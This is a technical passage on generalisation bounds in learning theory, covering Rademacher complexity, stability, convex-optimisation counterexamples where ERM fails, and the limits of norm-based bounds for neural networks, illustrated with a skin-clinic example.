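When BR/γ = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the last two terms are 0.20 and 0.012, which add up to about 0.21. Bandeira and colleagues state the bound with the larger sample-based term, which gives a total of 0.24. The smaller term is enough here because BR/√n limits the complexity on every sample. If w has norm 1, BR/γ = 10 means that L̂_γ counts every example that is on the wrong side of the boundary or less than R/10 from it. In a million dimensions, the VC dimension of linear rules is at least a million, so the VC inequality gives no useful bound at n = 10,000.

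A larger γ counts more photographs as errors but shrinks the main term of the bound. Suppose B = R = 1, and 3% of the clinic's photographs have a margin below 0.1 while 8% have a margin below 0.2. The bound is then 0.24 for γ = 0.1 and 0.19 for γ = 0.2. The clinic can compare several values of γ if it accounts for the choice. Fixing ten candidates in advance and giving each a tenth of δ adds only 0.004 to the bound. Kakade and colleagues also give a version that holds for all γ at once, but its main term is twice as large, and at BR/γ = 10 the total is about 0.43.

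Support vector machines (SVMs), which are widely used linear classifiers, come close to minimising this bound. When some linear rule separates the two labels, the SVM finds the w of smallest norm for which every training margin is at least 1. With γ = 1, L̂_γ is zero, and the smallest norm gives the smallest complexity term. But the norm of the trained w depends on the sample, so B needs the same treatment as γ.

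The main term of the bound stays at 2BR/(γ√n) even when almost no training example has a small margin. *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (2025) uses the contraction lemma within a finer argument to prove a bound whose 1/√n term shrinks as the share of small-margin examples falls. That bound contains an unspecified constant, so it can't be used to calculate a figure for the clinic.

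### Measuring the complexity by training on coin tosses

For a class without a convenient formula, the clinic can measure the complexity. It keeps the 10,000 photographs, replaces the diagnoses with coin tosses, and finds the rule in H with the lowest error e on these labels. The estimate of Rad(F) is ½ − e. Bartlett and Mendelson point out that one sample and one set of tosses are enough. Replacing one photograph together with its toss changes the worst gap by at most 1/n and the estimate by at most 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality, applied to the gap minus twice the estimate, then gives with probability at least 1 − δ

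L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + (1 − 2e) + 3√( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

for every h in H. If the best linear rule has an error of 0.47 on the tosses, the margin is 0.06 + 0.037, or about 0.10.

The difficulty is finding the best rule. If training on the real labels stops short of it, the training error is higher but the guarantee still holds. Stopping short on coin-toss labels, however, makes the class look less flexible than it is. If the lowest possible error on the tosses is 0.45 but the search ends at 0.47, the clinic would add 0.06 where the theorem requires 0.10. Finding the linear rule with the fewest errors is computationally hard in general, and for neural networks there is usually no way to tell how far the search is from the optimum. Imperfect training therefore gives only a lower bound on the complexity, and a guarantee needs an upper bound.

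A variant by Bartlett, Stéphane Boucheron and Gábor Lugosi works without random signs. It uses the largest difference, over all rules in H, between the error on one half of the sample and the error on the other. Reversing the labels in one half and running ERM on the whole sample finds this difference, so the variant has the same weakness.

Rademacher complexity has algebraic properties that can be used to bound it without searching the whole class. Bartlett and Mendelson show that enlarging a class never lowers its complexity, that multiplying every function by c multiplies the complexity by |c|, and that the complexity of a sum of classes is at most the sum of their complexities. Weighted averages of functions in a class have the same complexity as the class itself, because an average cannot correlate with the random signs better than its best member does. So bounding the complexity of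 a weighted vote among many simple rules only requires searching the simple rules.

### Comparison with the VC dimension

Rademacher complexity depends on the distribution of the inputs. The class H that memorises finite sets has complexity 1 if the inputs are real numbers that never repeat, so the bound is as vacuous as the VC bound. If the only input is instead the patient's age in whole years, with 100 equally common values, then about 100 of every 10,000 patients share each age. The rule that best fits the tosses follows their majority at each age. With 10,000 patients, the complexity is then about 0.08, and the training error of any rule in the class is within about 0.09 of its true risk.

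Rademacher complexity also handles real-valued outputs directly. The earlier estimates of the probability of malignancy, which never decrease with diameter, form a class with infinite pseudo-dimension. On any sample, though, each estimate is a weighted average of thresholds with outputs 0 and 1, so the class has the same Rademacher complexity as those thresholds, 0.008 at n = 10,000. Squared error between numbers from 0 to 1 is 2-Lipschitz, so the expected worst gap in squared error is at most 2 × 2 × 0.008 = 0.032. Unlike bounds based on the fat-shattering dimension, this one does not require choosing a scale γ.

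Bartlett and Mendelson prove that the resulting bounds are never much worse than those based on the VC dimension. The VC dimension is easier to use because it takes no data or computation once someone has worked out a formula for the class, but Rademacher complexity requires either an optimisation over the class or a separate argument like the one for linear scores.

### Covering numbers and local complexity

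A general way to bound the complexity of an infinite class is to approximate it by a finite one. The covering number N(u) is the smallest number of functions such that every function in F is within u of one of them, where distance means the root-mean-square difference on the sample. For functions with values between −1 and 1, replacing each function by its nearest representative changes the correlation with the tosses by at most u, so Massart's lemma gives Rad_S(F) ≤ u + √(2 ln N(u)/n). For a model with p weights of size at most b, Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, bound ln N(u) by p ln(2bΛ/u + 1), where Λ is the most the output can change when every weight moves by at most 1. Dudley's integral combines all scales by the chaining argument described earlier, and yields

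Rad_S(F) ≤ 4ε + (12/√n) ∫ √(ln N(u)) du

with u running from ε to half the size of the largest function. When N(u) grows like a power of 1/u, as it does for classes of finite VC dimension, the integral stays finite as ε goes to zero, so there is no factor of ln n. The constants are large, however. For diameter thresholds N(u) is about 2/u², and the integral gives 0.12 at n = 10,000, against 0.043 from Massart's lemma and a true value of 0.016. For linear classes, as Kakade and colleagues note, the direct argument is sharper than covering numbers even in its rate.

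Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson (2005) point out in *Local Rademacher Complexities* that ordinary Rademacher complexity takes the maximum over the whole class, although a learner is likely to end up among the few predictors with small error. It can therefore give no better rate than 1/√n. The local version includes only predictors whose risk is within r of the best. This helps if the variance of the excess loss is at most a constant times its mean, which is true for squared error on a bounded convex class. Predictors close to the best in risk then have almost the same losses as the best one, so only small differences can correlate with the random signs. In a class with p parameters, the complexity at radius r is typically of order √(rp/n), which equals r when r = p/n. The excess risk is then at most a constant times this r, plus a term of order ln(1/δ)/n, so the rate improves from √(p/n)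 to p/n.

Jiao and colleagues compare the two rates for regression with neural networks, assuming that training finds the exact minimiser. For a target function of ten variables with smoothness of order two, the squared error falls as n^(−0.22) with the global argument and as n^(−0.29) with the local one. Ignoring constants and logarithms, these rates give errors of 0.046 and 0.019 at a million examples.

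### Computer-checked proofs

Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) checked much of this theory in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. Their *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* covers symmetrisation, McDiarmid's inequality, Massart's lemma, both linear classes and Dudley's integral. The work took more than two years, most of it by hand. One of the hardest points, which textbooks usually skip, was whether the worst gap over an uncountable class has a well-defined probability distribution. They proved the bound for countable classes and then extended it to classes in which some countable subset comes arbitrarily close to every member, provided that the functions vary continuously with their parameters.

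*AI4SLT* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026) added the local theory, which the earlier project left out, and used it to derive the faster rates for least-squares regression. The development has about 30,000 lines and took about 500 hours of supervised work. The researchers planned the proofs, and Claude Code, an AI agent running Opus 4.5, wrote them.

### Shifting the whole class

Adding a fixed function g to every function in F does not change the Rademacher complexity, because for any set of tosses the maximum changes by (1/n)(σ₁g(z₁) + … + σₙg(zₙ)), which is zero on average. Under Bartlett and Mendelson's definition, which takes absolute values, the complexity can change by an amount of order 1/√n. For classifiers, the equivalent operation is to reverse every rule's answer wherever a fixed classifier g outputs 1. Two labellings that differed before still differ afterwards, so the number of labellings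 on any set of points stays the same, and so does the VC dimension. Ebtekar and colleagues prove the same for the Natarajan and DS dimensions.

Suppose the clinic reverses its linear rules' answers for every mole whose diameter, in tenths of a millimetre, is odd. The new class also has d = 11, and its margin at n = 10,000 is still 0.14. No doctor would expect such a rule to work, but the new class is no more complex than the class of ordinary linear rules by either measure.

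The bound BR/√n doesn't require small weights, because B matters only as the radius of the set of allowed weight vectors. By the same argument, the weight vectors within distance B of any fixed w₀ form a class of exactly the same complexity as those within distance B of zero, as long as someone chooses w₀ before seeing the data.

Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate the problem this leaves with functions on the whole numbers 0 to 18, in arithmetic where 19 counts as 0. In the three observations, 4 maps to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The function x fits them, and so does x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, although it maps 0 to 9 rather than to 0. The first is one of the 361 functions of the form ax + b, and the second is one of the 361 of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b, which is the same class shifted by x³ − 4x². Both classes have the same learning-theory guarantee against overfitting, so the reason for trying ax +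 b first has to come from knowledge or assumptions about the problem.

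## Learning problems where uniform convergence fails and learning succeeds

In binary classification, no algorithm can learn a class that lacks uniform convergence, but this is not true of learning problems in general. Vapnik noticed a trivial exception, in which any class, however large, gains one predictor that has a lower loss than all the others on every example. ERM always returns that predictor, so it learns the problem however misleading the other predictors' training errors are. *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) recounts that Vapnik excluded such cases with a stricter definition of successful learning, and then gives nontrivial examples.

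### Two ERM rules for one class

Suppose a clinic has a million patients, and some of them may belong to a single family that carries a rare mutation. Each predictor in H has a set A of patients. It outputs the full list of patients in A for anyone in A, and "none" for anyone else. The example is from Daniely, Sabato and colleagues (2013), *Multiclass Learnability and the ERM principle*, with patients as the inputs.

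If the sample contains a family member, that patient's label lists all of A, so ERM is easy. If all the labels are "none", many predictors have zero training error. The good rule then returns the predictor that always outputs "none", and the bad rule returns the one whose set A contains every patient not in the sample.

If nobody carries the mutation, the good rule is right about everyone. After 10,000 random draws, the bad rule is wrong about the 99% of patients it has not seen, and it needs about 4.6 million draws to reduce its error to 1%. If there is a family, the good rule errs only when the sample misses all of its members. If its members have total probability ε or more, this happens with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, so n = ln(1/δ)/ε examples are enough. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is 300 examples, however many patients there are. With infinitely many possible inputs, 300 examples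 are still enough for the good rule, but no sample size is enough for the bad rule.

Uniform convergence fails whichever rule the clinic uses, because H still contains the bad rule's predictor. The good rule succeeds because, for any true A, it can return only two predictors, the correct one and the one that always answers "none". Daniely and colleagues turn this into a general bound by counting the labellings that a particular algorithm can output, instead of all those in H.

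Daniely and colleagues also show that the worst ERM rule for a class needs a number of examples proportional to its graph dimension. The graph dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that has a reference labelling such that, for every subset, some predictor in the class agrees with the reference on exactly that subset. In the example it is a million, while the Natarajan dimension is 1. With K labels the graph dimension is at most 4.67 log₂K times the Natarajan dimension, or about 11 times for five diagnoses, so ERM rules can differ this much only when there are very many labels. They conjectured that every class has a good ERM rule whose sample size depends on the Natarajan dimension. Brukhim and colleagues later refuted this by constructing an unlearnable class of Natarajan dimension 1.

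### Convex losses in many dimensions

Stochastic convex optimisation means choosing a vector w from a bounded convex set to minimise an expected loss, where the loss on each example is a convex and Lipschitz function of w. Below, w has length at most 1 and the losses are 1-Lipschitz unless stated otherwise. Linear prediction with a convex loss is one such problem. Its loss depends on w only through a single linear score, so the earlier bound BR/√n gives uniform convergence in any number of dimensions.

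Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a convex problem in which uniform convergence fails. Suppose a clinic wants to estimate the typical values of k measurements, but each record omits each measurement with probability 1/2. The loss of an estimate w on a record is the distance between them, counting only the measurements present. For simplicity, let every measurement be zero, so that w = 0 has a true risk of zero.

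A given measurement is absent from all n records with probability 2⁻ⁿ. If the number of measurements k is at least 2ⁿ, the chance that at least one is absent from every record is above 63%. The vector with a 1 in that position and zeros elsewhere has zero training loss, so ERM may return it. Its loss is 1 on every new record that includes the measurement, so its true risk is 1/2. For 20 records, 2ⁿ is about a million measurements.

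The zero vector is also a minimiser, so a better tie-breaking rule would help. With infinitely many measurements, however, adding the small penalty 0.01 Σ 2⁻ⁱ(wᵢ − 1)² to the loss leaves only one minimiser. Only the penalty affects the coordinates whose measurements never appear, and it pulls them towards 1 until w reaches the maximum length of 1. Each squared coordinate counts half the time, and a length of at most 1 is no smaller than its square, so the true risk is at least 1/2, compared with 0.01 for the zero vector.

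Feldman (2016), in *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, reduced the required dimension from 2ⁿ to 6n. He takes 2^(k/6) unit vectors in k dimensions, any two of which have an inner product of at most 1/2. Each example is a random subset V of these vectors, and the loss is the larger of 1/2 and the highest inner product of w with a vector in V. If n is at most k/6, then with probability above 1/2 some vector belongs to none of the sampled subsets. Choosing that vector as w gives the minimum training loss of 1/2. A new subset contains the vector with probability 1/2, in which case the loss is 1, so the true risk is 3/4.

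Feldman also showed that a similar failure occurs with smooth losses, whose gradients change gradually, and with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values. If the losses are bounded but not Lipschitz, ERM can fail in two dimensions at any sample size. *The Sample Complexity Of ERMs In Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff, 2023) proved that Feldman's lower bound for ERM is tight up to logarithmic factors. The table ignores constants and logarithms.

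| Goal | Examples needed | For k = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform convergence | k/ε² | 100,000,000 |
| Success of every ERM rule | k/ε + 1/ε² | 10,000,000 |
| Success of the best methods | 1/ε² | 100 |

A single pass of stochastic gradient descent needs only 1/ε² examples. In the version given in *Learning From An Optimization Viewpoint* (Sridharan, 2012), the algorithm starts at w = 0 and uses each example once, moving w a distance proportional to 1/√n against the gradient of the loss on that example. If w becomes longer than 1, the algorithm scales it back to length 1. It returns the average of all the vectors along the way. Each vector depends only on earlier examples, so its loss on the next example is an unbiased estimate of its true risk. The average has an expected excess risk of at most about √(2/n), or 0.014 at n = 10,000, in any number of dimensions.

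The other standard method is regularisation, which minimises L̂(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖² for some λ > 0. On the clinic's incomplete records it returns w = 0, because the objective is now λ/2 higher at the vector with a 1 in the missing position.

Regularisation is usually a substitute for limiting the length of w, but a length limit does not work here. Within any radius r, the vector with r in the missing position has a training loss of 0 and a true risk of r/2. The clinic could keep that risk small by choosing a small r, but if the true measurements formed a vector of length 1, r would have to be close to 1, so no single radius suits both distributions.

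### When every minimiser fails

The finite-dimensional examples so far have a good minimiser alongside the bad ones. Feldman asked whether the only minimiser could be a bad one in a dimension proportional to n. *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Burla and Livni, February 2026) showed that it can. For every n, the paper constructs a distribution over convex losses in 6n dimensions. With probability at least 1/2, every w whose training loss is within about n^(−3/2) of the minimum, including the unique exact minimiser, has an excess risk above a fixed constant.

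In their construction, each example is a whole number drawn at random from 1 to 2n, so the sample misses at least half of the numbers. The vector w consists of a message part and a code part. An error-correcting code assigns a direction in the code part, known as a codeword, to every string of 2n plus and minus signs, so that codewords for different strings are well separated. The loss on the number i combines three main terms:

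- A penalty applies when the code part is close to a codeword whose string has a plus in position i.
- A linear term, averaged over the sample, pulls the message part towards a record of which numbers were drawn.
- A linking term pulls the code part towards the codeword of the string that best matches the message part. It is the maximum of many linear functions, so it is convex.

The minimiser's message part matches the string that has a minus for every number in the sample and a plus for every other number, so its code part points towards that string's codeword. This codeword incurs no penalty on the training examples but incurs one on at least half of new draws. Small quadratic terms make the minimiser unique.

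The result rules out repairing ERM by choosing a better minimiser, as the good rule does for the family with the mutation. It also rules out one explanation of why convex problems can be learned from few examples, namely that a typical solution that fits the data will generalise. Burla and Livni do not claim that this failure occurs on most convex problems. The excess risk their proof guarantees is small, below 0.006 even for the exact minimiser, but it does not shrink as n grows.

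Gradient descent on the whole sample can fail in the same way if it runs for too long. With a step size of η and T steps, its excess risk is small when ηT is about √n and η is small enough. For n = 10,000, one suitable choice is a step size of 0.000001 and 100 million steps. On a problem like the one above, running 10,000 times as many steps brings the training loss so close to the minimum that the result overfits. Every convex problem still has some w that generalises and has a training loss within about 1/√n of the minimum, such as the regularised solution. Whether all near-minimisers can fail at once is still open for tolerances between n^(−3/2) and n^(−1/2).

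### Algorithmic stability

An algorithm is stable if changing one training example changes its output only a little. Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff introduced the most widely used version, uniform stability, in 2002. An algorithm has uniform stability γ if, for any two samples S and S′ that differ in one example, the losses of the two trained predictors differ by at most γ on every possible example. The definition does not involve the size of H.

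The expected generalisation gap is then at most γ. Let z be one of the training examples and z′ a fresh draw. Because z and z′ have the same distribution, the loss on z of the predictor trained with z has the same expected value as the loss on z′ of the predictor trained with z′ in place of z. The expected gap is therefore the expected difference between the losses on z′ of two predictors whose training samples differ in one example, and these losses are at most γ apart.

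Regularised ERM is stable for convex, 1-Lipschitz losses. Let S and S′ be samples of n examples that differ in one example, let w and w′ minimise the regularised objective on S and S′, and let r be the distance between w and w′. The penalty makes the objective strongly convex, so the objective on S is at least λr²/2 higher at w′ than at w. It is also at most 2r/n higher, because w′ minimises the objective on S′, which differs from the objective on S only in one example's loss, and that loss is 1-Lipschitz with weight 1/n. So r is at most 4/(λn), and the losses of w and w′ on any example differ by at most the same amount.

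The penalty also raises the training loss above its minimum, at a cost of at most λ/2 relative to the best w. The expected excess risk is therefore at most

λ/2 + 4/(λn)

which is smallest at λ = √(8/n), where it equals √(8/n). For n = 10,000 this is 0.028, in any number of dimensions. Misleading vectors remain in the class, so uniform convergence still fails, but the proof has to control only the vector that the algorithm returns.

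Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that stability characterizes learnability in general learning problems, as uniform convergence does in binary classification. For bounded losses, a problem is learnable exactly when some algorithm is stable, in a weaker average sense, and its training loss approaches the minimum as n grows.

A bound that holds with probability 1 − δ is harder to get than one in expectation. For losses between 0 and 1, Bousquet and Elisseeff applied McDiarmid's inequality, which lets the effects of all n examples accumulate and multiplies γ by about √n. With γ = 0.014, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, their bound is about 7. Feldman and Vondrak (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, improved the rate, but their formula still gives about 3. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Algorithmic Stability I*, proved that the gap is at most a constant times

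γ ln(1/δ) + √( ln(1/δ) / n )

and that no better rate is possible from uniform stability alone. Without the constant, this is 0.06.

### What stability requires

Uniform stability is useless for a deterministic classifier under the 0–1 loss. Two values of this loss differ by 0 or 1, so a stability constant γ below 1 means that replacing one example never changes a prediction. Any sample can be turned into any other by replacing examples one at a time, so the classifier would have to make the same predictions whatever its training data. A proof by uniform stability must therefore use a continuous loss or a randomised algorithm.

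Interpolation causes a related problem. Suppose an algorithm always fits its training data exactly, and one photograph's label in the sample is changed from benign to malignant. On the photograph with its original label, the predictor trained on the original sample has loss 0 and the one trained on the altered sample has loss 1, so γ = 1 and the bound is vacuous. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) notes that classical stability bounds are often uninformative for such models. Averaging over samples drawn from D can avoid this worst case, but on-average stability by itself bounds only the expected gap.

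For gradient methods, the proofs usually need convex and smooth losses. Moritz Hardt, Benjamin Recht and Yoram Singer showed in 2016 that two weight vectors never move further apart when both take a small gradient step on the same smooth convex loss. Training runs on S and S′ therefore separate only at steps that use the replaced example, by at most 2η each time. Over T steps on randomly chosen examples, this happens about T/n times, so γ is about 2ηT/n. With η = 0.01, γ is 0.02 after one pass through the data and 2 after a hundred passes, so the guarantee disappears with long training. For convex losses that are not smooth, γ has an unavoidable extra term of order η√T. For nonconvex losses, such as those of neural networks, each step can increase the distance between the two weight vectors, even when both runs use the same example.

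Regularised ERM requires an accurate solver. In the problem with missing measurements, suppose n = 10,000, λ = 0.028, and the solver returns the vector with 0.1 in a position that no record includes and 0 elsewhere. The regularised objective is then only 0.00014 above its minimum, but the true risk is 0.05. *Stochastic Optimization and Data Science* (2026) uses a similar example to show that the optimisation error must generally shrink with the square of the target accuracy.

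Uniform stability is also hard to measure for a trained network. Measuring it requires finding the largest change in loss over all neighbouring training sets and all test inputs, which *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) describes as usually intractable for deep networks.

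## What the bounds give when applied to neural networks

Suppose the clinic trains a neural network with a million weights on 50,000 photographs to separate malignant from benign moles. The network has 20 weights per photograph and reaches zero training error. The classical bounds hold for every class of predictors, so the staff can apply them here by putting in the numbers.

### Counting settings and labellings

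With 32-bit weights, ln|H| is about 22.2 million. For δ = 0.05, the union bound gives

ε ≈ √( 22,200,000 / 100,000 ) ≈ 14.9

The bound is vacuous because a gap between two error rates cannot exceed 1. It falls below 1 at about 11 million photographs and reaches 0.1 at about 1.1 billion. Even rounding each weight to one bit gives a bound of 2.6 with 50,000 photographs. To get 0.1 from that many photographs, the class would have to be small enough for 180 bytes to identify any member. Compression bounds build on this fact by using short descriptions of a trained network.

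The VC inequality gives no useful bound either. A ReLU network with a million weights can have a VC dimension d well above a million, but even with d at one million, the bound falls below 1 only with about 44 million photographs and reaches 0.1 only with 8.6 billion. At n = 50,000, d exceeds 2n, so Sauer's lemma gives no information and the only limit on Π(2n) is the number of conceivable labellings, 2^(100,000). This gives ε = √(16 ln 2), about 3.3, which is lower than 14.9 only because 100,000 photographs have far fewer labellings than the network has settings.

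### Networks that fit random labels

Rademacher complexity had a better chance than VC dimension of giving a useful bound, because a class that shatters some set of 50,000 inputs might still fail to fit random labels on real images.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether standard networks fail in this way. They replaced every label in the training set of CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, with a random one. They trained four networks on these labels with the same settings as for the true labels. Two were convolutional networks, versions of Inception and AlexNet, which apply the same small filters all over an image. The other two were fully connected, with one and three hidden layers of 512 units. The table gives accuracies in per cent, without regularisation. On the true labels,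 all four networks reached a training accuracy of 100%.

| Network | Weights | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

Guessing among ten classes gives a test accuracy of 10%. Training took longer on random labels than on true ones, but only by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted the training set when its images were random noise. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network trained on random labels reached 95.20% accuracy on the training set and 0.11% on test images. With true labels and no regularisation, its test accuracy was 59.80%. When only some of the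 CIFAR-10 labels were random, the networks still fitted all the labels, and the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

This is nearly the coin-toss test described earlier. If the clinic's network fits the tosses perfectly, the test adds a margin of 1.016 to the training error. Imperfect training, the usual weakness of the test, does not matter here because a function class that fits every toss already has the highest possible complexity. Zhang and colleagues used ten label classes instead of two, but they expect the same result for two-class networks, with a Rademacher complexity close to 1.

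A more direct argument applies to any bound computed only from the class, the inputs and n. On random labels, the Inception network has a gap of about 90 percentage points, so a valid bound must be at least that large. The bound has the same value for the true labels, because the images are the same, but the actual gap is 14 points. Uniform stability has the same defect, because it is defined over every possible sample, including those with random labels.

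Regularisation does not reliably shrink the class enough to stop networks fitting random labels. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet with both weight decay, which penalises large weights, and dropout, which switches off random units during training, and it still fitted 91.18% of its random labels. On CIFAR-10, the Inception and fully connected networks fitted random labels perfectly despite weight decay, and only AlexNet failed to. Turning off weight decay and random cropping of the images lowered Inception's test accuracy on the true labels from 89.05% to 85.75%, so regularisation helped but does not explain why the network generalises.

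They also proved that networks need surprisingly few weights to memorise. A two-layer ReLU network with 2n + k weights can fit any labels on n different inputs with k measurements each:

1. Choose k input weights so that the weighted sum of measurements is different for every input, and sort the inputs by this sum.
2. Give each of n hidden units the same input weights but its own threshold, one just below each sum. The j-th unit then outputs zero on every input before the j-th.
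3. Set the n output weights in order. Only the first unit is active on the first input, so its weight can match the first label. The second weight can then correct the output on the second input without disturbing the first, and so on.

Each cropped CIFAR-10 image has 2,352 pixel values, so 102,352 weights are enough to fit any labelling of the 50,000 images. That is about a tenth of the clinic's million weights.

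### Norms and margins in place of weight counts

These results rule out bounds that treat all settings of the weights alike, but not bounds that depend on the weights that training finds. For linear scores, the margin bound 2BR/(γ√n) depends on the length of the weight vector, not the number of weights. In *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) proved a similar bound for deep networks.

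Take a ReLU network f with k layers and inputs of length at most R. The spectral norm sᵢ of the i-th weight matrix is the largest factor by which multiplying by the matrix can lengthen a vector. For each layer, fix a reference matrix before seeing the data, such as zero or the initial weights. To get bᵢ, take the vector of weights coming into each unit of layer i, measure its distance from the reference, and add up these distances. With probability at least 1 − δ, every such network satisfies

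L(f) ≤ L̂_γ(f) + Õ( R s₁s₂⋯s_k T / (γ√n) + √( ln(1/δ) / n ) )

T = [ (b₁/s₁)^(2/3) + … + (b_k/s_k)^(2/3) ]^(3/2)

where Õ leaves out constants and logarithms, including the logarithm of the width. The factors have the following meanings:

- L̂_γ is the share of training examples on which the score of the correct class does not beat every other score by more than γ.
- The product s₁s₂⋯s_k limits how far the scores can move when the input changes. A ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so a change of length 1 can grow to at most this product.
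- T measures how widely each layer spreads its weights. With zero as the reference, bᵢ/sᵢ is 1 if a single unit holds all the weight in a layer, and 500 if 500 units have perpendicular weight vectors of equal length.
- γ sets the scale of the scores, as in the linear margin bound, so only the ratio of the product to γ matters.

The proof uses covering numbers. It replaces the first weight matrix by the nearest one on a finite list, which introduces a small error, and each later layer multiplies that error by at most its spectral norm. Repeating this for every layer gives a finite list of networks, whose size is the product of the layers' list sizes. Dudley's integral then converts the size of this list into a bound on Rademacher complexity.

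Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, obtained a similar bound by asking how much random noise the weights tolerate before the scores move by a noticeable fraction of the margin. A PAC-Bayes theorem converts that tolerance into a guarantee. For layers of q units, their main term is

(R s₁s₂⋯s_k / γ) √( k² q (r₁ + … + r_k) / n )

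where rᵢ is the sum of the squared weights in layer i divided by sᵢ². This ratio lies between 1 and q, and is small when one direction dominates the matrix. Neyshabur and colleagues note that the final version of the bound by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky is always at least as good. The two agree, apart from constants and logarithms, when every unit in a layer has incoming weights of the same length and the reference is zero.

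Suppose the clinic's million weights form four 500 by 500 matrices, and make the optimistic assumption that R s₁s₂s₃s₄/γ is 1. If every ratio rᵢ equals r, the main term is √(0.64r). It is 0.8 when r = 1, the smallest possible value, and 8.9 when r = 125, which is typical of square matrices of random weights. Doubling every spectral norm without changing the margins multiplies either figure by 16. Neyshabur and colleagues also leave out logarithms when they compare their bound with the VC bound. For this network the VC bound is also 8.9, so the norm bound is better only if r is below q/k, which is 125, and it is no improvement for a network whose layers are still close to random.

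These bounds do, however, distinguish true labels from random ones. Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with both. The product of spectral norms was larger for random labels, and kept growing after the gap between test and training error had levelled off. Dividing it by the margins removed the growth. The margins alone looked much the same for both kinds of labels, but after division by the complexity term in the bound, they were clearly smaller for random labels. These normalised margins were much larger on MNIST, an easy dataset of handwritten digits, than on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, which sorts similar photographs into 100 classes, they were about the same as on CIFAR-10 with random labels. Bartlett and colleagues used the bound to compare distributions of margins, and did not calculate a guarantee from it.

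But a small norm is not a reliable sign of a good predictor. Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST exactly with a kernel method, choosing the smallest-norm solution. The norm was about 220 and the test error 1.2%. After they preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, the norm rose to 390 and the test error fell to 0.6%.

### Bounds that grow with the data

A generalisation bound with a large constant can still help explain how networks behave, as long as its value changes in the right direction. It should at least shrink as the training set grows. The norm-based bounds examined in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) do not.

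Nagarajan and Kolter trained fully connected networks of five layers, each 1,024 units wide, on training sets of different sizes from MNIST. They used stochastic gradient descent with one example per step, and stopped once the network classified 99% of the training examples correctly with a margin of at least 10. Using the same stopping rule for every training set size makes the networks comparable and keeps the first term of the bound, L̂_γ, at or below 0.01 when γ is 10.

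The test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), while the bounds of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky and of Neyshabur and colleagues grew at least as fast as n^(0.68). So with ten times as much data, the test error fell by a factor of about 2.7 and the bounds rose by a factor of 4.8 or more. Both bounds have √n in the denominator, so the norms in their numerators must together have grown at least as fast as n^(1.18). The product of the spectral norms alone grew in proportion to n. The distance of the weights from their starting values, which researchers had hoped would stay small, grew at least as fast as n^(0.4).

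Nagarajan and Kolter tested whether this growth could be avoided. Choosing a larger γ did not stop it. Measuring distances from a better centre than the initial weights would not help either, because two networks trained from the same start on separate samples also ended up further apart as n grew. The distance from the initial weights grew even with squared error instead of the usual cross-entropy loss, which can keep pushing weights outwards after the network has fitted the data.

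The norm-based bounds behaved better with larger batches, so the failure depends on the training method. The VC bound is far too large, but it does shrink like 1/√n, because the number of weights does not depend on the data. Replacing weight counts with norms removed the dependence on network size but made the complexity measure depend on n. Nagarajan and Kolter then proved that in some settings even the tightest possible uniform convergence bound fails.

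### Comparing complexity measures across thousands of networks

A complexity measure could still be useful if it ranked networks correctly, giving lower values to those with smaller gaps. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested more than 40 measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and varied seven hyperparameters: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and the optimiser. They trained every network to the same loss threshold.

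To score a measure, Jiang and colleagues took every pair of networks and checked whether the one with the higher value also had the larger generalization gap. Kendall's rank correlation averages the results, counting +1 for each pair in the right order and −1 for each pair in the wrong order. But a measure can score well by tracking a single hyperparameter. They calculated that a measure that perfectly reflects depth and is otherwise random would get a correlation of 0.362. So they also compared networks that differ in only one hyperparameter, and averaged the correlations over all seven hyperparameters. The depth measure then scores only 0.11.

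The measures that best predicted the generalisation gap overall were based on sharpness, which is how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly. Several of these came from PAC-Bayes bounds. Gradient noise and training speed also predicted the gap to some extent, but many norm-based measures predicted it poorly. The bound based on the product of spectral norms had a strong negative correlation with the gap, so networks with a higher bound tended to generalise better.

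Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues objected to averaging in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020), because a theory that predicts the effect of width correctly but the effect of depth wrongly has failed, even if its average score is respectable. They compared 24 measures on the same two datasets, using more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments that varied width, depth, learning rate and training set size. They scored each measure by its worst result over all the changes of settings.

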